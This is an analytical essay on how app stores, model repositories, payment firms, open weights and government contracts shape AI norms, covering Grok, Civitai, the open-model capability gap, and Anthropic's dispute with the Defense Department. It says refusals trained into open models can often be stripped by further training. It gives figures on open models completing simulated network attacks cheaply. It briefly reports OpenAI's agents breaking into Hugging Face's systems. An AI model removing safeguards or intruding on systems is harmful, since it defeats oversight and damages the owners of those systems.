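Regulators were pressing xAI at the same time. The UK's Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations in January, and Indonesia blocked Grok. The country-by-country restrictions look more like a response to governments than to Apple, because Apple's rule is the same everywhere while laws differ. X also changed features on its website, which Apple does not control. Apple's influence is clearest in the final changes to the Grok app, since xAI had to satisfy Apple's reviewers to publish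 that update. The letter is Apple's own account to senators who had accused it of doing nothing, but it describes specific rejections.

### Do large developers get more patience?

Apple's guidelines allow it to remove, without notice, apps used mainly for pornography or the "objectification of real people". Apple gave Grok several chances to comply. In January 2021 it had given the much smaller Parler 24 hours to produce a moderation plan, and then suspended it.

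App stores have reasonable grounds for treating X more gently than a nudify app, since most people use X for something else and removing it would punish them too. Apple also showed small developers some leniency in January, when it warned several of them before removing any apps.

But a large developer can also sue the store. Associated Press' *Musk says he's suing Apple for not featuring X and Grok* (2025) reports that Musk threatened legal action in August 2025 because Apple had left X and Grok out of a list of recommended apps. X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI later that month. If Apple had removed Grok the following January, Musk's lawyers could have presented the removal as further proof that Apple favored OpenAI, its partner on the iPhone.

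Size does not always protect a developer from removal. In August 2020 Apple removed *Fortnite*, one of the world's most popular games, hours after its maker, Epic Games, added a payment system that avoided Apple's commission. The violation was easy to verify and directly threatened Apple's revenue. In Grok's case, Apple had to judge how much moderation was enough, and the harm fell mostly on people outside Apple's business.

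The Tech Transparency Project also found that Apple's pressure on the Grok app had not affected every app that uses Grok. Uncensored AI, a small app made by a developer in Tokyo, generated its images with Grok and undressed the person in a test picture on request. The developer said he had not known Grok could do this, and he tightened his settings. Apple can make one app stricter, but the lab that supplies its model can still supply other apps under looser conditions until someone reports them.

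### Laws and lawsuits that open the phone

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, has required Apple since March 2024 to let iPhone owners in the EU install apps from other stores. Some developers can also offer apps directly from their websites. Apple may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the phone and its operating system, but the law gives it no general right to reject an app for being distasteful.

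The Act remains in force, and Apple has called for its repeal. In April 2025 the Commission fined the company €500 million for restricting how developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store, and Apple appealed. Rival stores have struggled. MacPaw, a Ukrainian software company, announced in January 2026 that it would close its European iPhone store, citing Apple's complex and changing terms.

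Japan's smartphone competition law took full effect on December 18, 2025. Apple allows alternative stores in Japan, but not direct downloads from websites. The law lets Apple and Google justify restrictions needed to protect young people, security or privacy if no less restrictive measure would work, so it leaves more room for a safety norm than the European law does. In June 2026 Apple replaced its guidelines' references to the EU and Japan with a statement that other distribution exists in "some markets and certain platforms", according to ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026).

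In the United States, Epic Games has done more than Congress to weaken Apple's and Google's control over app distribution. It sued both companies in August 2020, after each had removed *Fortnite* from its app store.

The trial judge in Epic's case against Apple rejected Epic's main federal antitrust claims but ordered Apple to let apps link to other ways of paying, according to The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple’s appeal over the App Store contempt finding*. Apple allowed the links but charged a 27 percent commission on purchases made through them. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and banned any commission on those purchases. That December, an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but told the judge to reconsider what Apple could charge, as Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025) reports. On June 30, 2026,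 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal of the contempt finding only, according to Mealey's *High Court Limits Review In Epic, Apple Antitrust Row* (2026).

This case will not bring rival stores to American iPhones, whatever the Supreme Court decides. An app with a payment link still has to pass Apple's review, but the link could let its developer avoid the commission Apple collects for access to its customers.

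In Epic's case against Google, a jury found in December 2023 that Google had illegally monopolized the distribution of Android apps. The judge ordered Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play for three years and to give them access to Play's catalog. Google could impose safety and content requirements on those stores but, if challenged, would have to prove they were strictly necessary. An appeals court upheld the order in July 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to suspend it that October. In November, Epic and Google proposed a settlement that would replace parts of the order with a program making approved rival stores easier to install.

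The Google order partly addresses the worry that a duty to serve competitors would prevent reasonable refusals. Under the order, Google could still refuse, but it had the burden of justifying its refusals. By contrast, after the studios were separated from their theaters, nobody had the job of deciding which exclusions were justified.

### Hot Tub, an app Apple would never have sold

Apple's ban on pornography is one of its oldest private norms. Steve Jobs, then its chief executive, said in 2010 that keeping pornography off the iPhone was a "moral responsibility", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Users could always view pornography in the phone's browser, so in practice the norm applied only to apps.

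On February 3, 2025, AltStore PAL, an independent store for iPhones in the EU, began offering Hot Tub, an app for browsing adult material without advertisements or tracking. MacRumors' *EU's AltStore Gets First Native iOS Pornography App* (2025) describes it as the first dedicated pornography app made for the iPhone. Apple would have rejected it from the App Store, but AltStore set its own content rules.

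Hot Tub still had to pass notarization, Apple's check on iPhone apps distributed outside its store. IBTimes UK's *Steve Jobs Would Be Furious* explains that the review covers fraud, security and whether the app works. Hot Tub passed, and AltStore advertised it as the "world's 1st Apple-approved porn app", according to Thurrott.

Apple objected to the word "approved". Domus' *Apple has “approved” a porn app for the iPhone, sort of* (2025) prints a statement in which Apple said it "would never offer" the app "in our App Store" and that the European Commission required Apple to allow it. It warned of risks to children and said such apps would damage trust in the iPhone. It also complained that operators "like AltStore and Epic" might not share its concern for safety.

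Epic replied that its own European store did not offer Hot Tub or any other pornography app. But according to MacRumors' *Apple Says It Doesn't Approve of EU Porn App* (2025), Epic had given AltStore a grant that let it distribute its apps for free. Apple also said it had raised concerns with the Commission in December, and the Commission had not stopped the release.

The Production Code lost much of its force when large theater chains chose to show an unsealed film. In the EU, one small store was enough to get Hot Tub onto iPhones, although most iPhone owners had never installed that store and Apple kept its own ban. Epic's decision suggests that a new store may keep much of an old norm if it wants parents and large developers as customers.

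The evidence suggests a smaller effect on safety than either side's statements implied. Hot Tub gave adults who wanted pornography a convenient app and better privacy. Children might find pornography easier to reach than before, but they could already find similar material in a browser unless their parents had restricted it. Hot Tub is therefore good evidence that the law ended Apple's veto over content on EU iPhones, but not that ending it caused much harm.

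### The control that remains

Apple marks the guidelines that also apply to notarization. The February 2026 edition divides the rules most relevant to AI apps as follows:

| Rule | App Store | Notarized apps elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden features | Yes | Yes |
| No encouragement of physically dangerous activities | Yes | Yes |
| Permission before sharing personal data with third-party AI | Yes | Yes |
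| No overtly sexual material | Yes | No |
| Filters and reporting for user-generated content | Yes | No |
| Filters and reporting for chatbots | Yes | No |

A sexual chatbot that the App Store would reject could therefore pass notarization if it complied with the other rules. But Apple can block an app from installing through any route if its developer deceived the reviewers. Since October, its ban on apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation has also applied to alternative distribution, according to *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Opening the iPhone to other stores took many decisions about taste away from Apple, but Apple still has a list of absolute prohibitions and can add to it unless regulators object.

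In August 2025 Google announced that Android phones with its services would install apps only from developers who had proved their identity, even if the apps came from outside Google's store. The requirement was due to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and to expand to other countries from 2027. Google would check who made an app but would not review its content. This could make it harder for an expelled developer to return under another name. But F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source Android apps, warned that the plan could end its project because many of its contributors would have to register with Google. Google later promised a way for experienced users to install apps from unverified developers after accepting warnings.

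Neither kind of control applies to a website. A chatbot needs little from a phone except a screen, a keyboard and an internet connection, so it loses less than most apps when run in a browser. Apple tells rejected developers in its guidelines that "there is always the open Internet". If Apple had removed Grok in January 2026, iPhone owners could still have used the same chatbot in Safari. xAI would have lost the convenience of Apple's payment system and new customers who look for apps in the store, and the threat of this was apparently enough to make it revise the app more than once.

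## Model repositories and open weights: norms for models anyone can download

Grok runs on servers that xAI controls, so xAI can change how Grok behaves for every user. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot change the copies that other people have downloaded.

Most people get weights from a model repository, a website that stores models for others to download. Hugging Face hosts models of every kind, while Civitai specializes in models that generate images and video. A repository can delete a model or refuse to list it, so it may limit access to it even after the developer has lost control of it.

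### What a lab gives up by publishing weights

Like a cloud platform, a lab that hosts its own model can filter requests and answers, and it can ban customers. If someone finds a way around a safeguard, the lab can fix the safeguard for everyone at once. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights.

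Developers train refusals into the model, so they come with the download. But users can often undo them by training the model further. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered when it tested recent open models on hacking tasks.

| Control | Model on the lab's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Cut off a known customer | No longer possible |
| Monitoring and filters | Cover every request | Cover only people using a host that applies them |
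| Trained refusals | The lab can strengthen them at any time | Users can often remove them |
| Limits on training data | The model lacks some skills | Last until someone trains the model further |
| Withdrawal | Ends all use | Existing copies keep working |

Leaving material out of the training data can be effective, as the image model Stable Diffusion shows. Stability AI trained the first versions, released in August 2022, on largely unfiltered web images, then filtered out adult images for version 2.0, released that November. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, searched Civitai for sexual content made with each version. They found more than 179,000 results for the 1.x versions, 128 for 2.x, and more than 300,000 for a 2023 version for which Stability AI appears to have stopped filtering.

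The versions also differed in design, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. Users who disliked version 2.0 could keep using the earlier ones, because Stability AI could no longer take them back. The filter probably did much more to keep sexual images out of version 2.0 than to reduce the total number people made.

Few developers report taking such precautions. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular open video models and found that only two developers said they had filtered sexual material from the training data. No developer described training the finished model to resist this kind of misuse.

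### Licenses and gated downloads

A developer can attach a license to published weights. Meta's Llama licenses, for example, forbid using the models to develop weapons. But a license is only useful against someone the developer can identify and sue. In the gatekeeper model, the chance of detecting a person who breaks the terms at home is close to zero.

Licenses have more effect on companies that run models for other people. Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models from July 31, 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the company would comply by removing Stability AI's core models from its own image generator on July 30. People who had already downloaded those models could keep using them.

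Many of the strongest open models have no such restrictions. The research group Epoch AI classifies the weights of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all from Chinese companies, as unrestricted.

Some developers restrict who can download their models instead. Hugging Face lets them require an account, contact details and acceptance of terms, and they can approve each applicant individually. But an approved user can pass the files on. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan.

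### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai's users had published 232,164 models and related files by January 2025, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025). About 94 percent were adapters, small add-on files that change what a larger image model produces. Creators had tagged 33,804 adapters, about 15 percent of the models surveyed, as imitating a specific real person. Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 of the people imitated, most often actors. Civitai banned explicit images of real people on its own site, but it could not see what users made with adapters they had downloaded.

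Civitai sold memberships and "Buzz", a currency that users spend on generating images, so it needed to accept card payments. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that pressure from payment companies first led the site to ban depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes. Civitai still allowed models of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped creators from earning money on them.

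Despite these concessions, Civitai lost its card processor and said it would stop taking cards on May 23, 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated May 22, then banned all models and images of real people. Civitai described the ban as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the removals that week.

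Civitai also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed days earlier. The Act deals with publishing intimate images without consent, but Civitai's ban covered even innocent fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. The deadline and the breadth of the ban suggest that the payment companies influenced Civitai more than the law did, although the new laws may have been one reason those companies were nervous.

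404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another repository, Tensor.Art, soon "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, also under pressure from payment processors. The two sites competed for users but both depended on payment processors, so switching between them did little to help users avoid the restrictions.

### Where the deleted models went

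Civitai's users had begun copying models earlier in May, when they saw that stricter rules were coming. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they uploaded the copies to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate website showed what each file really was.

Wagner and Cetinic's records showed that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media found about 5,000 of them, roughly a tenth, on Hugging Face. The true loss was probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because people also kept private copies and may have saved the most popular models first. But newcomers could no longer find such a model by searching Civitai for a celebrity's name.

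Hugging Face earns most of its money from businesses, so payment companies had less power over it. Its content policy bans sexual content created without explicit consent, but 404 Media found nothing in it that expressly forbids models of real people. Two of the copied models imitated Vladimir Putin, which someone might want for satire. Kamachee and colleagues take the stricter view that models designed for sexual deepfakes broke the policy. They cite reporting that some stayed online for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

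Kamachee and colleagues also argue that removing a model reduces harm even when copies exist elsewhere, because the extra difficulty of finding one stops some people. This is convincing for sexual deepfakes, because many of the people who make them have little technical skill and may give up if the tool is hard to find. It is less convincing for a model that could help design a biological weapon, because one determined group might need only a single copy, and deleting nine copies out of ten would then achieve little.

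### How long a closed lab's restraint lasts

Suppose a lab develops a dangerous capability and offers it only through its own servers. If the best open-weight model gains the same capability L months later, the lab's restraint has kept it under control for about L months. Several groups have estimated L.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the world's best model between January 1 and May 28, 2026. The estimate uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available, found the most recent date on which the world's best model at the time was not significantly better, and counted the days since.

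The test for "significantly better" is generous to open models. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

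AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

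More recent estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, compared the length of tasks models could complete and found that open models lagged by about 4.4 months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days open models took to match earlier frontier scores. On December 3, the figure was 93 days for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

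A gap of three to seven months between closed and open models gives defenders a little time to prepare. A software company with access to the best closed model can use it to look for flaws in its own code before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. But the number of months does not show how much more capable the closed models are. Zvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that open models are fewer months behind than before, but that "the months are denser now", meaning AI improves more in each one.

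### When the measured gap misstates the delay

Public benchmarks may make L look shorter than it is. Developers can tune a model to do well on them, and Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for these tests may run them badly and lower their scores.

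The estimates also mostly start counting when a lab releases a model. If a lab tests a finished model privately for three months before release, and an open model matches it four months after release, the capability has stayed under the lab's control for seven months. Complete secrecy could keep it there longer, because once a lab sells access, competitors can catch up sooner by training their own models on the model's answers, a practice called distillation.

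Other facts make L too optimistic. An attacker does not need a model that succeeds as reliably as the closed one. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one attempt out of ten. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If each attempt by Kimi K3 has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

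1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that one run of the attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. But the simulated network had no defenders, and a real company might notice the first few failed attempts and block the attacker.

A rival closed lab can also shorten the delay. If it starts selling the same capability under looser rules after R months, the delay from the first lab's restraint is only the smaller of L and R. Someone could end it sooner by stealing the weights.

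### The case for open weights

This dispute reached Washington in July 2026 because of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced on July 16 and planned to release as open weights by July 27. Some US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, urged the government not to restrict open weights. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reported 77 signatories early on, and the version Microsoft posted in August lists about 270.

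The signatories argue that open models create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as among model developers. Customers can keep their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Outside researchers can examine a model for flaws, and defenders can use models as capable as the attackers'. The signatories say that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few companies. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

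AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights, which supports the argument about scrutiny. The argument about private power has a precedent in the Production Code, which kept lawful films about controversial subjects out of the best theaters for years. A company that controls the only capable models could impose its own views in the same way, and open weights would give its critics an alternative.

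Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out machines on which customers run open models. This motive explains less about why Google and OpenAI signed, since their businesses depend on closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that both signed and that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline.

Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on July 27. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that stopping US businesses from using open models would not stop criminals. He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but doubted that wide access would always help defenders more than attackers. He warned that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years. He called for mandatory safety tests of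 all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said this would work only if China took part.

Both sides could point to events in computer security. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems that month, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, according to an October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Software companies can respond by shipping fixes faster. There may be no equally quick response to a new disease, so a success in computer security is weak evidence about biology.

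Amodei's proposal would replace the lab's private norm with law. It would also have to cover open models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk apparently do not include them.

Chinese developers dominate open-weight models, as Axios notes, so the Chinese government's decisions also affect how long a US lab's restraint lasts. If China required a license to publish weights, it could delay a release and so lengthen L outside the country, but it could not recall weights that people abroad had already downloaded.

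### Does hardware create a new gate?

Few people can run the largest open models at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Holding them takes 44 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each, or ten of Nvidia's H200 data-center chips, and running the model takes additional memory.

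Most users therefore pay a company to run such a model for them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, already processes more than 40 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) a day, about twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. A host can monitor requests, filter answers and close accounts, so it could restore much of the control that the developer gave up.

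But Fireworks, Together AI, Baseten and several other hosts compete to run the same downloadable models, so a customer refused by one may go to another. Some hosts also promise not to keep customers' data, which attracts both researchers who want to protect private tests and people with something to hide. A host that began recording every request could lose both groups.

A customer can also avoid these hosts by renting raw machines, since the cloud company does not normally see what a model running on them is doing. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, 16 H200s would cost $48 an hour, which a criminal group could afford.

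Hardware is a stronger barrier for someone who has only a home computer, but it may not last long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If large open models match the frontier after four months, the hosts would have at most about eight months before people could run an equally capable model at home.

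## One lab's limits when a rival will supply: Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A rival lab can end another lab's restraint sooner than an open-weight model can, by selling a similar product on looser terms. This happened in 2026, when Anthropic insisted on two limits to military use of its Claude models and the US Department of Defense turned to other suppliers.

### The limits and the demand to drop them

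The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave it looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But Anthropic always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

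These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not read the department's requests to Claude, so it had almost no chance of detecting a breach, and it could not shut off a model it had delivered. The limits were also narrow. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not know whether Claude had been used in a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and that such a use would not have violated the limits.

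At first, the department did not treat the limits as a threat. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, during talks about using Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The military would then have been restricted only by the law and the department's own policies, which the department can rewrite.

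Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defense. It was hard to reconcile labeling Anthropic a danger with treating it as indispensable.

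Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on March 3.

The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but Anthropic feared the penalty would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue, at least twenty times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The government was the more powerful gatekeeper in this dispute because many companies need defense contracts, and Hegseth had threatened to withhold them from anyone who dealt with Anthropic.

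### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, and tied its limits largely to existing law and policy. In a message to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". After the message leaked, Anthropic published an apology for it.

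Google and xAI also supplied the department, and they probably accepted the "any lawful use" wording too, since Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services include it. OpenAI's announcement shows that Anthropic's limits somewhat influenced what a rival wanted to promise in public. No rival is known to have kept the power to forbid a use that the government considered lawful, which Anthropic had wanted. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity.

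Military work itself was not the issue. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between the military and all four companies, including Anthropic.

### What the department lost by switching

In early March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the beginning of September. On September 10 Emil Michael, the official in charge of the department's technology, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's products and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that Maven, a system the military uses in its operations, had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the department had stopped using Claude.

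Replacing Claude therefore took about seven months. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in calling the change a success. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference mainly to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents. Neither remark is a careful comparison of the models.

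Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model. This dependence gave Anthropic some leverage in February, but only for as long as the Pentagon would need to switch to another supplier. Other agencies had more trouble doing without Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying it in April, and *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that agencies were still asking for it. A better model can win back a customer lost for political reasons, but Anthropic did not use Mythos to make the department accept the two limits.

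### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor had raised doubts about whether the company might cut off its software. The executive had asked about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. According to Michael, Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions to its limits if the department called in real time. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's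 business. But he argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two limits concerned broad areas of use. It had told the department about them in advance, could not switch Claude off, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. This answers most of the worry about a sudden cutoff. The offer to grant exceptions by telephone is harder to defend, because Anthropic would have been judging particular operations during an emergency. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction beyond its usage policy.

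Thayer's concession leaves a fairly narrow disagreement. The department may choose a supplier that accepts its terms, and a company may refuse to sell on those terms. The two sides disagree about what a company may require once the military relies on it, and about whether the government may punish it for refusing.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the two designations rested on different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The statute she applied concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage a system, which did not describe Anthropic. She noted that Michael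 had emailed Amodei about the contract on March 4, a day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here".

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. The other law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this does not require a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the department would eventually need new versions. The majority also thought the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on AI. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

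On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Vincent reported in October that seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

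For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but Hegseth's wider ban on dealing with Anthropic has no legal force. Even if Anthropic won every remaining appeal, that would not restore its two limits, because Lin agreed that the department is free to choose another supplier. The lawsuits may still affect what other companies do. A lab considering a similar limit might accept losing a contract, but it also has to consider the risk of a designation that could frighten away its other customers.

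### The pause commitment

On February 24, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic also gave up its unilateral commitment to pause. No evidence connects the two events, and Anthropic refused the department's demand two days later.

The original policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer, if it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Version 3.0 replaced this requirement with a public roadmap of safety goals, external review and risk reports. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) says the risk reports are due every three to six months. The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

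Anthropic still has a weaker commitment to pause. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* points out that it applies only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It would not require Anthropic to stop if they believed it was in second place.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the decision. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also told reporters that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation had influenced the decision (Firstpost). A third reason, which had little to do with rivals, was that the capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than the company expected (AI Productivity, *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy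 v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*), so it could be hard to tell when the old rule required a pause.

Competition alone cannot explain the timing, because Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. The pledge was easy to make then because the dangerous capabilities seemed some way off. By 2026 the models were much stronger, and keeping the pledge might have meant stopping work while customers and investors turned to its competitors. thezvi thinks the competition explanation oversimplifies the decision but isn't wrong.

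The new text is better evidence than the company's explanations. Anthropic made the pause depend on its position relative to other labs, which suggests that competition mattered a great deal. If vague thresholds had been the main problem, it could have rewritten them and kept the pause unconditional. But competition is a more flattering reason than money, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two, because a lab that falls behind loses both revenue and influence over safety.

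Many critics now expected Anthropic to put some effort into safety, but only where this did not interfere with its business. Summarizing their reaction, thezvi wrote, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" and added that the current government would not help. Criticism continued into November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organized a public statement criticizing the company.

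Anthropic kept its military limits longer than its pause commitment, even though they put billions of dollars at risk. This counts against the view that a lab keeps a norm only when a gatekeeper forces it to. But most of Anthropic's business could continue under the military limits, while a pause would have held back its main product. Conviction may be enough for a lab to keep a norm until doing so threatens its place among the leading labs.

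### With one supplier, or with ten

Suppose Claude is worth 100 a year to the department, the best substitute is worth 95, and switching has a one-time cost of 20. If the department values freedom from the two limits at 10 a year, it gains 5 a year by switching and recovers the cost in four years. If there were no substitute, it would give up 100 a year to gain 10, so it would do better to accept the limits. With ten nearly identical suppliers and systems built to work with any of them, it would lose almost nothing by switching.

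Even a sole supplier might not have kept its limits, because a government has legal powers that an ordinary customer lacks. Hegseth had already mentioned the Defense Production Act, and he would have been more tempted to use it if he had had no other vendors. The producers that the Hollywood studios could keep out of their theaters had no similar power to make the studios show a film.

A shared limit also becomes less likely with more suppliers. If each rival had an independent 50 percent chance of insisting on Anthropic's terms, OpenAI, Google and xAI would all do so 12.5 percent of the time, and nine rivals would all do so about 0.2 percent of the time. In reality the choices aren't independent, because labs watch each other, and Anthropic's treatment may have discouraged the rest. Having alternatives didn't make the department more tolerant either, since Hegseth said he had many other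 vendors and still punished Anthropic.

Whether a sole supplier would have been better depends partly on whether the limits were right. If autonomous defenses would save soldiers' lives, a monopolist's mistaken refusal could leave them unprotected. If Anthropic was right that current models are too unreliable to kill without supervision, switching to a rival removed the contractual limit without necessarily providing a more reliable model. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which suggests that a rival's model could have similar faults.

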